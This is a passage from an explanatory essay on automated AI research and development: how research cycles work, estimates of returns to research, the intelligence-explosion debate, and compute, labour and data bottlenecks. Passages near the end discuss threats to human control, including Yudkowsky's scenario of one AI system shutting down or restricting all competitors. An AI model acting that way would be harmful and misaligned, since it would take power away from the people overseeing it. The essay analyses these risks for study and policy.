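# Automated AI research and development: speed, industry structure and human control

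## What AI research consists of and what it means to automate it

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes gathering data, inventing training methods, designing chips and building tools for AI systems to use. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do this work. It has drawn attention mainly because of a feedback loop in which better AI can do more research, and that research can produce better AI.

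The AI systems discussed here are large general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series. A model is a vast set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers until the model predicts text, code or images well. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to act as an AI agent, which uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. The companies that build the most capable models are called frontier developers.

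The daily work of AI research staff is less well documented than one might expect. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes two main jobs. It reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and build datasets. The jobs overlap, and both depend on other people who raise money, hire staff, and buy and manage the hardware. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Its model is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to track automation.

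### One improvement from start to finish

A hypothetical but typical example shows how the tasks fit together. A team at a frontier developer wants its next model to learn more from the same amount of computing.

The team begins by choosing a problem. Developers have more ideas than they have chips to test them on, so someone has to decide, for example, to work on the quality of the training text this month rather than on a new memory design. The scarce resource at this stage is judgment about what to pursue, which researchers call research taste. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities.

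Next the team needs an idea precise enough to test. It guesses that an older, cheaper model can grade every document, and that a new model will do better if it is trained without the worst half. Developers commonly use models as graders and already filter training data this way on a massive scale. Forming such a guess takes knowledge of earlier work and some imagination, so people are again the limiting factor. The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

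Then someone writes the code that grades the documents and passes those that score well enough to the training program. How long this step took used to depend on how quickly an engineer could write and debug the code, and this is one of the kinds of work AI has helped with most. One machine learning researcher at the Georgetown workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would otherwise have taken hours.

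With the code ready, the team trains two small models, one on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered text, and compares them. From this point, the pace depends more on chips and running time than on staff. The runs have to wait for free machines, and writing the code faster doesn't shorten a five-day run. The interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* point to the same limits: compute for large experiments, the collection of real-world data, and the time that experiments take to run.

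Suppose the filtered model scores slightly better. The improvement may be real, or it may come from luck or from a bug that let some of the test questions into the training text. Telling these apart takes experience, and a mistake matters because the next experiments build on the result. Human attention limits this step, though Forethought lists faster analysis and the elimination of subtle bugs among the gains that advanced AI could bring.

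A gain on a small model does not always carry over to a large one. The team therefore repeats the comparison at increasing sizes, each needing more compute than the last, and compute becomes the main constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that improvements in training methods were worth a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. Data can also run short at this stage. A filter that discards half the documents does no harm to a small model, which needs little text, but it may leave a large one without enough.

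If the filter still helps, it goes into the full training run along with many other changes. The run can occupy a large cluster of chips for weeks or months while engineers watch for failures, replace faulty hardware and restart the run after crashes. Evaluators then test the finished model's abilities and dangers. Automatic tests are quick, but tests of messy work, where instructions are vague and success is hard to measure, need people and realistic settings. Toner and colleagues find such tests badly underrepresented in current evaluations.

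Releasing a model to the public also requires engineering to keep the service stable and a commercial decision about timing. The feedback loop can begin before release, because researchers at frontier developers often use a new model in their own work before anyone outside can. The filter may therefore already be helping with the next round of research while the public still has the old model.

### What the computing power is for

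The story above involves three uses of computing power, or compute. Training compute goes into models that people will use, which in the story means the final training run. Experimental compute goes into testing ideas, including all the small and medium-sized models that the team trained and threw away. Inference compute goes into running models that have already been trained. This includes answering customers' questions, but also running the agents that write research code and the old model that grades documents.

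Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its 2024 R&D compute on final training runs and the other 90 percent on experiments. They found no public data on how much inference compute goes into research, though this amount helps determine how many AI researchers a company can run at once.

When a developer has a fixed stock of chips, using more of them to run agents that work on new ideas leaves fewer for testing those ideas. The total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year by one estimate, which eases this tradeoff but doesn't remove it.

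### Degrees of automation

AI can take over the steps of this cycle to very different degrees. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5:

| Level | Epoch AI's term | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing a write-up; the work itself does not change |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
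| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

In the invented case, coding the filter might be at level 4 and choosing the problem at level 2. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of automation at the company. The index uses Epoch AI's scale with the labels AL0 to AL5, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. On that index, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. Researchers in China proposed a different scale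 the same month, which also ends at Level 5. That scale ranks whole systems by their capacity for self-improvement, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, so its levels are not comparable with those in Anthropic's index.

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. AI systems may not need to do some of the tasks on a list based on human work, such as writing a memo to colleagues, and they may make progress in ways that no human researcher does. A count of automated tasks also doesn't show how much each task affects the overall pace of research.

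### Iteration time and elasticity

Iteration time is the time from proposing a design change to learning whether it worked and using the result. One round of the filter project might take ten days: three to write the code, one waiting for chips, five for the run and one to read the results. At that pace, the team completes about 36 rounds a year. Agents that write the code ten times as fast would shorten the round only to 7.3 days, raising the yearly total to 50 rounds, far short of a tenfold increase. If each round makes the model 1 percent better, the gain over the year would rise from 43 percent to 64 percent. To get much more, the team would have to shorten the run itself or carry out several experiments side by side, and both usually take more chips.

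Economists measure this kind of dependence with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. If 1 percent more experimental compute brings 0.4 percent more improvements a month, the elasticity is 0.4. At that elasticity, doubling the compute yields about 32 percent more improvements. A low elasticity often means that another input or step is the bottleneck, which limits the whole process however much the others improve.

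The output that matters most in this debate is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. One way to track it is to measure how long it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

### Automation, self-improvement and acceleration

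People use "recursive self-improvement" loosely. In its widest sense, the term covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every tool humans have made. In the strict sense, it means that AI systems design and build their own successors without human work, and those successors do the same. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

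AI R&D automation does not imply recursive self-improvement, which in turn does not imply self-sustaining acceleration. If a developer with a fixed stock of chips has agents write all its code while people still choose the experiments, that is AI R&D automation but not recursive self-improvement. It becomes recursive self-improvement in the strict sense when the company hands over the remaining decisions too, so that each generation of AI designs, trains and tests its successor alone. Progress can still slow down even if each generation is better than the last. For example, the first generation might double algorithmic efficiency in a year, the second might raise it by half the next year, and the third by a quarter the year after that. For self-sustaining acceleration, the yearly gains would have to grow on the same chips. In the simplest model, that happens only if a 1 percent rise in algorithmic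 efficiency raises the rate at which new gains arrive by more than 1 percent.

Self-accelerating progress does not, in principle, require full automation either. Cunningham and colleagues' definition holds the human workforce constant, not at zero, so people could still be doing part of the research. They also distinguish automation from automatability, meaning that AI can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might reach that point and still keep its researchers, because new methods spread slowly or because regulators require it.

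The argument that AI improving AI must lead to runaway progress long predates any system able to attempt it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

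Good's argument has an unstated premise, that each improvement is not too much harder to find than the last. If a new machine is twice as good at research as its predecessor but the next improvement is three times as hard to find, that improvement takes 50% longer than the last one. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection and add that a shortage of another input, such as compute or data, may delay further improvements. They note that stable growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. AI research could turn out differently because its product also does some of the research, but Good's reasoning alone cannot establish that it will.

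Writers also disagree about what would count as an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the word for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* defines it much less strictly, as years of AI progress within months or less. Even that pace would leave governments and companies little time to react.

Automating AI research raises three questions. How fast can the research go once machines do most of it, and will the pace keep rising or level off? Will the benefits go to one developer whose lead compounds, a few rivals, or the many firms that build and use more specialised systems? And who stays in control if, as Toner and colleagues expect, people can understand less of what automated research produces and have less time to review it?

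## The case for rapid self-accelerating progress

Good's argument works only if each improvement is not too much harder to find than the last. People who expect AI research to speed itself up sharply think software probably meets this condition. They also think better software could make AI much more capable on the chips a developer already has, a process they call a software intelligence explosion.

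In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated Good's idea as a question about returns on investment, asking how much extra thinking ability an AI system gains by using its thinking to improve itself. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each splitting atom released neutrons that could split further atoms, and the outcome depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to on average. If the average was below 1, the reaction would die away. In Fermi's reactor it was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

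The speed of reinvestment matters as well as the size of the return. A new chip factory takes years to produce a return, while a change to a program can produce one within hours. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100 times its value after a year with one that returns 1.001 times its value after an hour. If the proceeds are reinvested every hour, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year. Yudkowsky therefore expected self-improving AI to work on its own software first and on new hardware only later.

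The argument for high returns came largely from biology. Yudkowsky saw no sign in the fossil record that evolution needed ten times as long for each further gain in the brains of human ancestors, and thought human reasoning so inefficient that much better reasoning must be possible. This is weak evidence about AI research, because the pace of brain evolution doesn't show how much work the next improvement in a training method will take. Yudkowsky presented the size of the returns as an open problem, and later writers have tried to measure it from the records of software research.

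### Why automated researchers could do so much more

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can then run many copies. Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model at the time could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. Once a model can do everything an AI researcher does, its developer could multiply its research staff without hiring people or buying more chips.

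The first such models may need a lot of computing to run, though. If a model needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect models to need less computing as software improves.

Automated researchers could also think faster than people. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Each system would do a year of human thinking in about 12 days. Faster thinking helps in a way that adding researchers doesn't, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Yudkowsky observes that an extra decade seems to advance science much more than extra scientists do.

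Skills could also spread faster among AI systems than among people. In 1999 more than 50,000 people played a single game of chess together over the internet against Garry Kasparov and lost after 62 moves. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but it could not copy one player's skill into the others. Yudkowsky argues that AI systems could do this, though he concedes that the example is weaker than it looks because Kasparov was reading the team's forum during the game. A developer that trains a better model can replace every copy of the old one at once, while a university needs years to train each new researcher.

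### When progress speeds up

If a developer handed its research to a million AI systems, the pace of progress would make one big jump and could then rise or fall. Eth and Davidson use a single number, r, to determine which would happen. This number, called the returns to research, is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency is the amount of research work a fixed stock of chips can do. Making models smarter also counts as an efficiency gain, measured by the number of extra copies that would have been equally useful.

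Write S for software efficiency and E for cumulative effort. The definition then amounts to S = E^r, in suitable units. To double S, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But if AI systems do all the research, effort per month is proportional to S, and each doubling starts with twice the research capacity of the last. Dividing the extra effort by the extra capacity gives the ratio of one doubling time to the previous one:

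2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r = 1, software keeps doubling at a steady rate. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and when r is below 1, each takes more.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If r is 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much effort as the last but takes only 0.79 times as long, so the second takes about 2.4 months. If r is 0.7, each needs 2.69 times as much effort and takes 1.35 times as long, so the second takes about four months.

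| Time needed, in months | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Third | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.3 |
| Fifth | 1.2 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| All five (a 32-fold gain) | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 13 | 30 | 160 |

With r at 1.5, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so even an endless series of them adds up to a finite total of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 15 months. Taken literally, this means efficiency would be infinite by then. That is impossible, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall towards zero as software approaches physical limits. The contrast in the last row still holds. If nothing else intervenes, a thousandfold gain takes 13 months with r at 1.5 and more than 13 years in the other case.

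Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 but the first doubling takes only a month. Software then improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this is perhaps similar to the recent yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined, and it would come when AI could already do all the research.

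### If ideas get harder to find

An obvious objection is that easy discoveries come first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort was rising substantially across a range of industries, products and firms while output per researcher fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density. Sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research behaves the same way, ever more effort may bring only steady progress.

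Proponents reply that r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Even at r = 1.5, the eleventh doubling needs about 100 times as much effort as the first. Progress still accelerates, because by then the same chips do about 1,000 times as much research. The chip industry had no such loop, since denser chips did not bring a matching increase in the number of chip engineers. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 7 for the historical returns to hardware research, which they say may be somewhat too high. So r may be far above 1 even for chip hardware, the classic case of ideas getting harder to find.

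Diminishing returns remain a good reason to doubt that r is above 1 everywhere. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues' work gives an r of about 0.32, as Epoch AI notes in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* At that value, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. A software intelligence explosion is possible only if AI research has much higher returns than research in general.

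### Measuring the returns

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn that this shortcut probably overstates the returns in computer chess by a lot. They fitted fuller statistical models to five kinds of software. The ranges below should contain the true value with 90 percent probability; the chess range is an approximation based on the standard error of 0.15.

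| Field | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision (recognising images) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best use of limited resources) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Chess has by far the best data. Whenever the developers of the open-source program Stockfish adopt a change, they estimate how much it adds to playing strength. Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent amounts of computing and measured effort by the number of tests. In the other four fields, it had only an average growth rate for efficiency, and it measured effort by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. It describes the result as an update on a single data point and gives more weight to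 chess, where r is probably just below the threshold.

However, chess programs are not much like large language models, and Eth and Davidson rely mainly on computer vision. They then raise their estimate of r for two reasons. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and instructions, multiply the gains from better training. New abilities also add to research capacity in ways that efficiency figures miss. Each could double r, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4.

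But all of the estimates come from years when researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments. Eth and Davidson lower their guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply is fixed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a stricter allowance for experimental compute, which divides r by about three and puts it below 1.

Davidson and Houlden make their adjustments one at a time:

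- They start with 1.4, the figure for vision.
- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows smarter models.
- They raise it to about 4 for improvements after the main training run.
- They lower it to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing.
- They lower it again to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have the easy discoveries that each larger scale of hardware opens up.
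- They end at 1.2, because returns probably get worse as software matures.

The full estimated range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60 percent chance that r is above 1. The result is sensitive to each step of the calculation. For example, the doubling near the start is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead and leaving the other steps unchanged gives an r of about 1.0, which is the threshold. Epoch AI doesn't regard the data as strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone, and that seems right. The measurements make self-sustaining acceleration a serious possibility, but they don't show whether r will be above or below 1 when it matters.

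### How fast and how far

AI would speed up research well before it could fully automate it. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) models the transition from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would take a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Effective compute would grow at least 5-fold a year over this period and might grow 100-fold, because spending would rise and AI would do more of the research. At those rates, the transition would take between two and six years.

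Davidson thought the first stage would likely take about three years, followed by less than one more year to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly every cognitive task. This would not require a sudden breakthrough. But Davidson gave about a 40 percent chance that the first stage would last more than five years, mainly because AI may become good at some tasks long before it can do the rest.

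Davidson and Houlden's forecast starts when AI can do all AI research. Besides r, it depends on two main unknowns: the initial speed-up and how far software is from its limits.

Replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast multiplies research labour by 900. Progress would speed up by much less, because experiments would still share the same chips. A survey of five AI researchers implied that software would improve about 10 times as fast, and a simple economic model gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

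They put the limits of software 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first systems able to automate AI research. Part of this estimate comes from comparing such a system, which they assume takes about 10^28 calculations to train, with a human brain, which performs about 10^24 over a lifetime of learning. They widen this gap of four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six. The rest is their guess at how far the brain falls short of an ideal learner, given that the brain receives little data for its size, much of that data is irrelevant to any one job, and biology constrains its design.

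These projections extend far beyond past experience. Davidson and Houlden cite an Epoch AI finding that the efficiency of training GPT-2 rose 100-fold in three years, and that there is no record of a much larger gain over any period. They consider it especially uncertain how much further efficiency can rise before it reaches its limits.

Their model also accelerates more gently than the worked example above, which assumes that doubling the research workforce doubles the pace. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption is that it raises the pace by only 23 percent, because researchers working side by side get in each other's way and labour is only one input. For r = 1.5, each doubling then takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.79, and the 15 months in the example become about 45.

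They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges, which gave the following odds:

| Progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of progress here means a year of recent gains from chips and software combined. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of those gains, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software gains. At the median initial speed-up of 8, a developer would achieve that within a year without accelerating further. The 60 percent figure therefore depends more on the initial speed-up than on any later acceleration. Ten years of progress in one year would require substantial acceleration at the median speed-up, and enough distance from the limits for that acceleration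 to last.

The time needed to train each new model hardly changes these odds, since a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

### Speed, industry and control

If this view is right, the fastest change will come inside AI companies, and the rest of the economy will lag. Davidson expected that, if AI remained under human control, its use would take about ten years to spread from 20 percent to more than 95 percent of economic tasks, though the abilities might arrive in three. Growth and employment figures would then be poor warning signs.

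The crucial question for the AI industry is whether a small lead grows. Suppose two developers follow the worked example a month apart and learn nothing from each other. With r at 1.5, the leader's software is 1.2 times as efficient as its rival's at the start and 2.7 times a year later. With r at 0.7, the ratio falls from 1.3 to 1.1 over the same period. Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in which a seven-day lead becomes large enough for one AI system to shut down or restrict all its competitors. At the opposite extreme, many projects trade improvements so freely that none gets far ahead. Yudkowsky thought the first more likely because the returns would be so high, but took the second more seriously after seeing how quickly open-source chess programs improved by sharing ideas.

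Human control would be difficult in either case, because governments usually need weeks or months to respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in a few years. People would then face decisions about new weapons of mass destruction or AI-enabled autocracies in rapid succession. Many of these decisions would be hard to reverse, and people could not always leave them to later, wiser AI systems.

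Rules based on chips would also become much less effective. Many proposals require safety tests for models above a certain amount of training compute, but rapid software progress would let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less and less compute. A freeze on new chips would not stop AI progress either. Eth and Davidson warn that, even if r is below 1, software alone could keep AI improving at roughly today's overall pace for about another year.

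## The case for gradual progress limited by bottlenecks

Many economists and AI researchers expect AI to speed up its own development but doubt that this acceleration can sustain itself for long. Research needs several inputs at once, and automation makes only some of them plentiful. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that explosive growth in finite systems usually slows into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes extreme. Nobody yet knows at what point AI research would slow in this way.

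### The slowest step

The simplest limit comes from Amdahl's law. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors does little to speed up a program if part of it has to run in sequence. Similarly, if a research cycle takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days of that work instant, the cycle still takes 10 days, so it is only ten times faster.

The gains also shrink well before that limit. If AI does its share ten times as fast as people did, the cycle takes 19 days. At a hundred times the speed it takes 10.9 days, and at a thousand times 10.1, so the last tenfold improvement saves less than a day. The remaining 10 days might be a training run, a person checking the results or, for products such as medicines, a physical test.

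For this reason Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts. Suppose training a model requires two procedures that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves it, the total compute can fall by at most half. Progress is quick for a while and then stalls until AI starts helping with the other procedure. Some procedures also have natural limits. If a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the tuning of software to new chips and model sizes in this category. Engineers always have more tuning to do, but each round can improve efficiency only so far.

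The weak point in this reasoning is that the 10 percent may shrink. If AI learns to do half of what remains, the limit rises from ten times to twenty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separately models how better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and how it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. By design, the model leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, but even AI that could do every human research task would need chips to test its ideas.

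### Labour and compute

Economists call two inputs complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with lorries and drivers, and substitutes if one can stand in for the other. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Inputs are complements if their elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

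The standard formula for combining inputs keeps this elasticity constant. If labour and experimental compute have equal weights and the elasticity is 0.5, the formula becomes:

research output = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute)

With both inputs at 1, output is 2 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1. Multiplying labour by a thousand while keeping compute the same raises output only to 2 ÷ (0.001 + 1) = 1.998, and even unlimited labour could not raise it above 2.

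The answer changes a great deal with the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 266 | none |

Researchers at Epoch AI have pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, at about that value, AI software could never improve more than six times as fast as it does now. Even that pace would slow as ideas became harder to find.

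Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research and thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. It objects that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automation could change the ratio by a factor of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster.

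A deeper problem is that the ceilings in the table assume the current mix of staff and chips is the right starting point, which nothing in the formula justifies. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a world that has today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual. With a ceiling of 6, the formula would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could never make progress more than six times as fast as Bob does alone, yet today's AI companies surely exceed that rate already.

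### Evidence from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They assembled 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they could see how the companies changed their mix of the two.

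The first version of the analysis compares labour with raw compute and estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The second compares labour with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimates an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

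The results differ because the two versions measure different prices. In both, spending shifted from staff towards computing. One version uses the price of raw compute, which was falling, so companies seem to have bought more because it got cheaper. The other uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because models grew so quickly. Companies that spend a growing share of their budget on experiments as they get more expensive probably cannot do without them.

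Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first version's estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

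### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

A separate argument concerns training compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the training efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, reversed the known improvements and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

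They found most of the missing gain by comparing models of different sizes. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, a 2017 design that replaced the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one that took larger models. Extrapolating this trend to the scale of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text adds a factor of 3.7, and all other changes together add a factor of 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360, and the Transformer and the better rule account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

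AI companies may have become more efficient largely by using a few good algorithms at ever larger scale, as their compute budgets grew about fourfold a year. That source of progress would run out if the stock of chips were fixed. This dependence on scale also makes the rate of progress hard to define, because the rate varies with the baseline. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger models gains 63 percent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with an ordinary Transformer.

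This evidence is suggestive but limited. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the comparison with LSTMs extrapolates the measured trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls that extrapolation heroic and notes that AI also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

One reply is that researchers found such algorithms because compute was growing. Researchers who expect much larger compute budgets next year have good reason to look for methods that suit them, and they might find other methods if budgets were fixed. Davidson accepts this account of the past, which is one reason Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of r for a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI suspects that large gains that don't depend on scale are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise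 have found them already.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) grants that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, the returns to research, and could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion. Halving Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 gives 0.6, although this may count part of the effect twice.

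### The data bottleneck

Forecasters usually count any gain that extra compute does not explain as "algorithmic". Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of this progress comes from better training data. The main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it similar to the questions on standard tests.

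AI companies also pay scientists, doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they commission copies of popular websites for agents to practise on. Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such material, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge reasons that if AI needs this much instruction for every new skill, it still lacks something essential to learning. Covering all human knowledge this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and it seems unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

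Millidge offered little hard evidence but proposed a test that would train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han ran such a test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), using public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The modest figure for designs fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most changes since the Transformer have brought small gains.

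These models were tiny by commercial standards, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text. They also did not test artificial data or the later stages of training, which have produced many recent gains. But most of the improvement they measured came from choosing better parts of the same public archive of web pages, and better selection cannot keep producing gains indefinitely.

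The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that automated researchers could do much of this work themselves, since it consists largely of training on different data and comparing the results. That seems right for filtering, but it is less clear what happens once AI surpasses the experts. Developers would then have to create examples better than any person could provide, which Forethought agrees is harder than collecting examples.

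Forethought expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it. If every step takes 50 percent longer than it otherwise would, steps that were getting shorter still get shorter. The argument depends on that percentage staying constant as AI improves, and nobody has measured whether it does. Forethought is less confident about the period before research is fully automated. There is plenty of data on coding but much less that demonstrates research taste, and this shortage could delay full automation.

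### Whether small experiments can replace large ones

People who expect acceleration think automated researchers could manage without more chips by choosing experiments better, running smaller ones, and using small models to predict how large models will behave.

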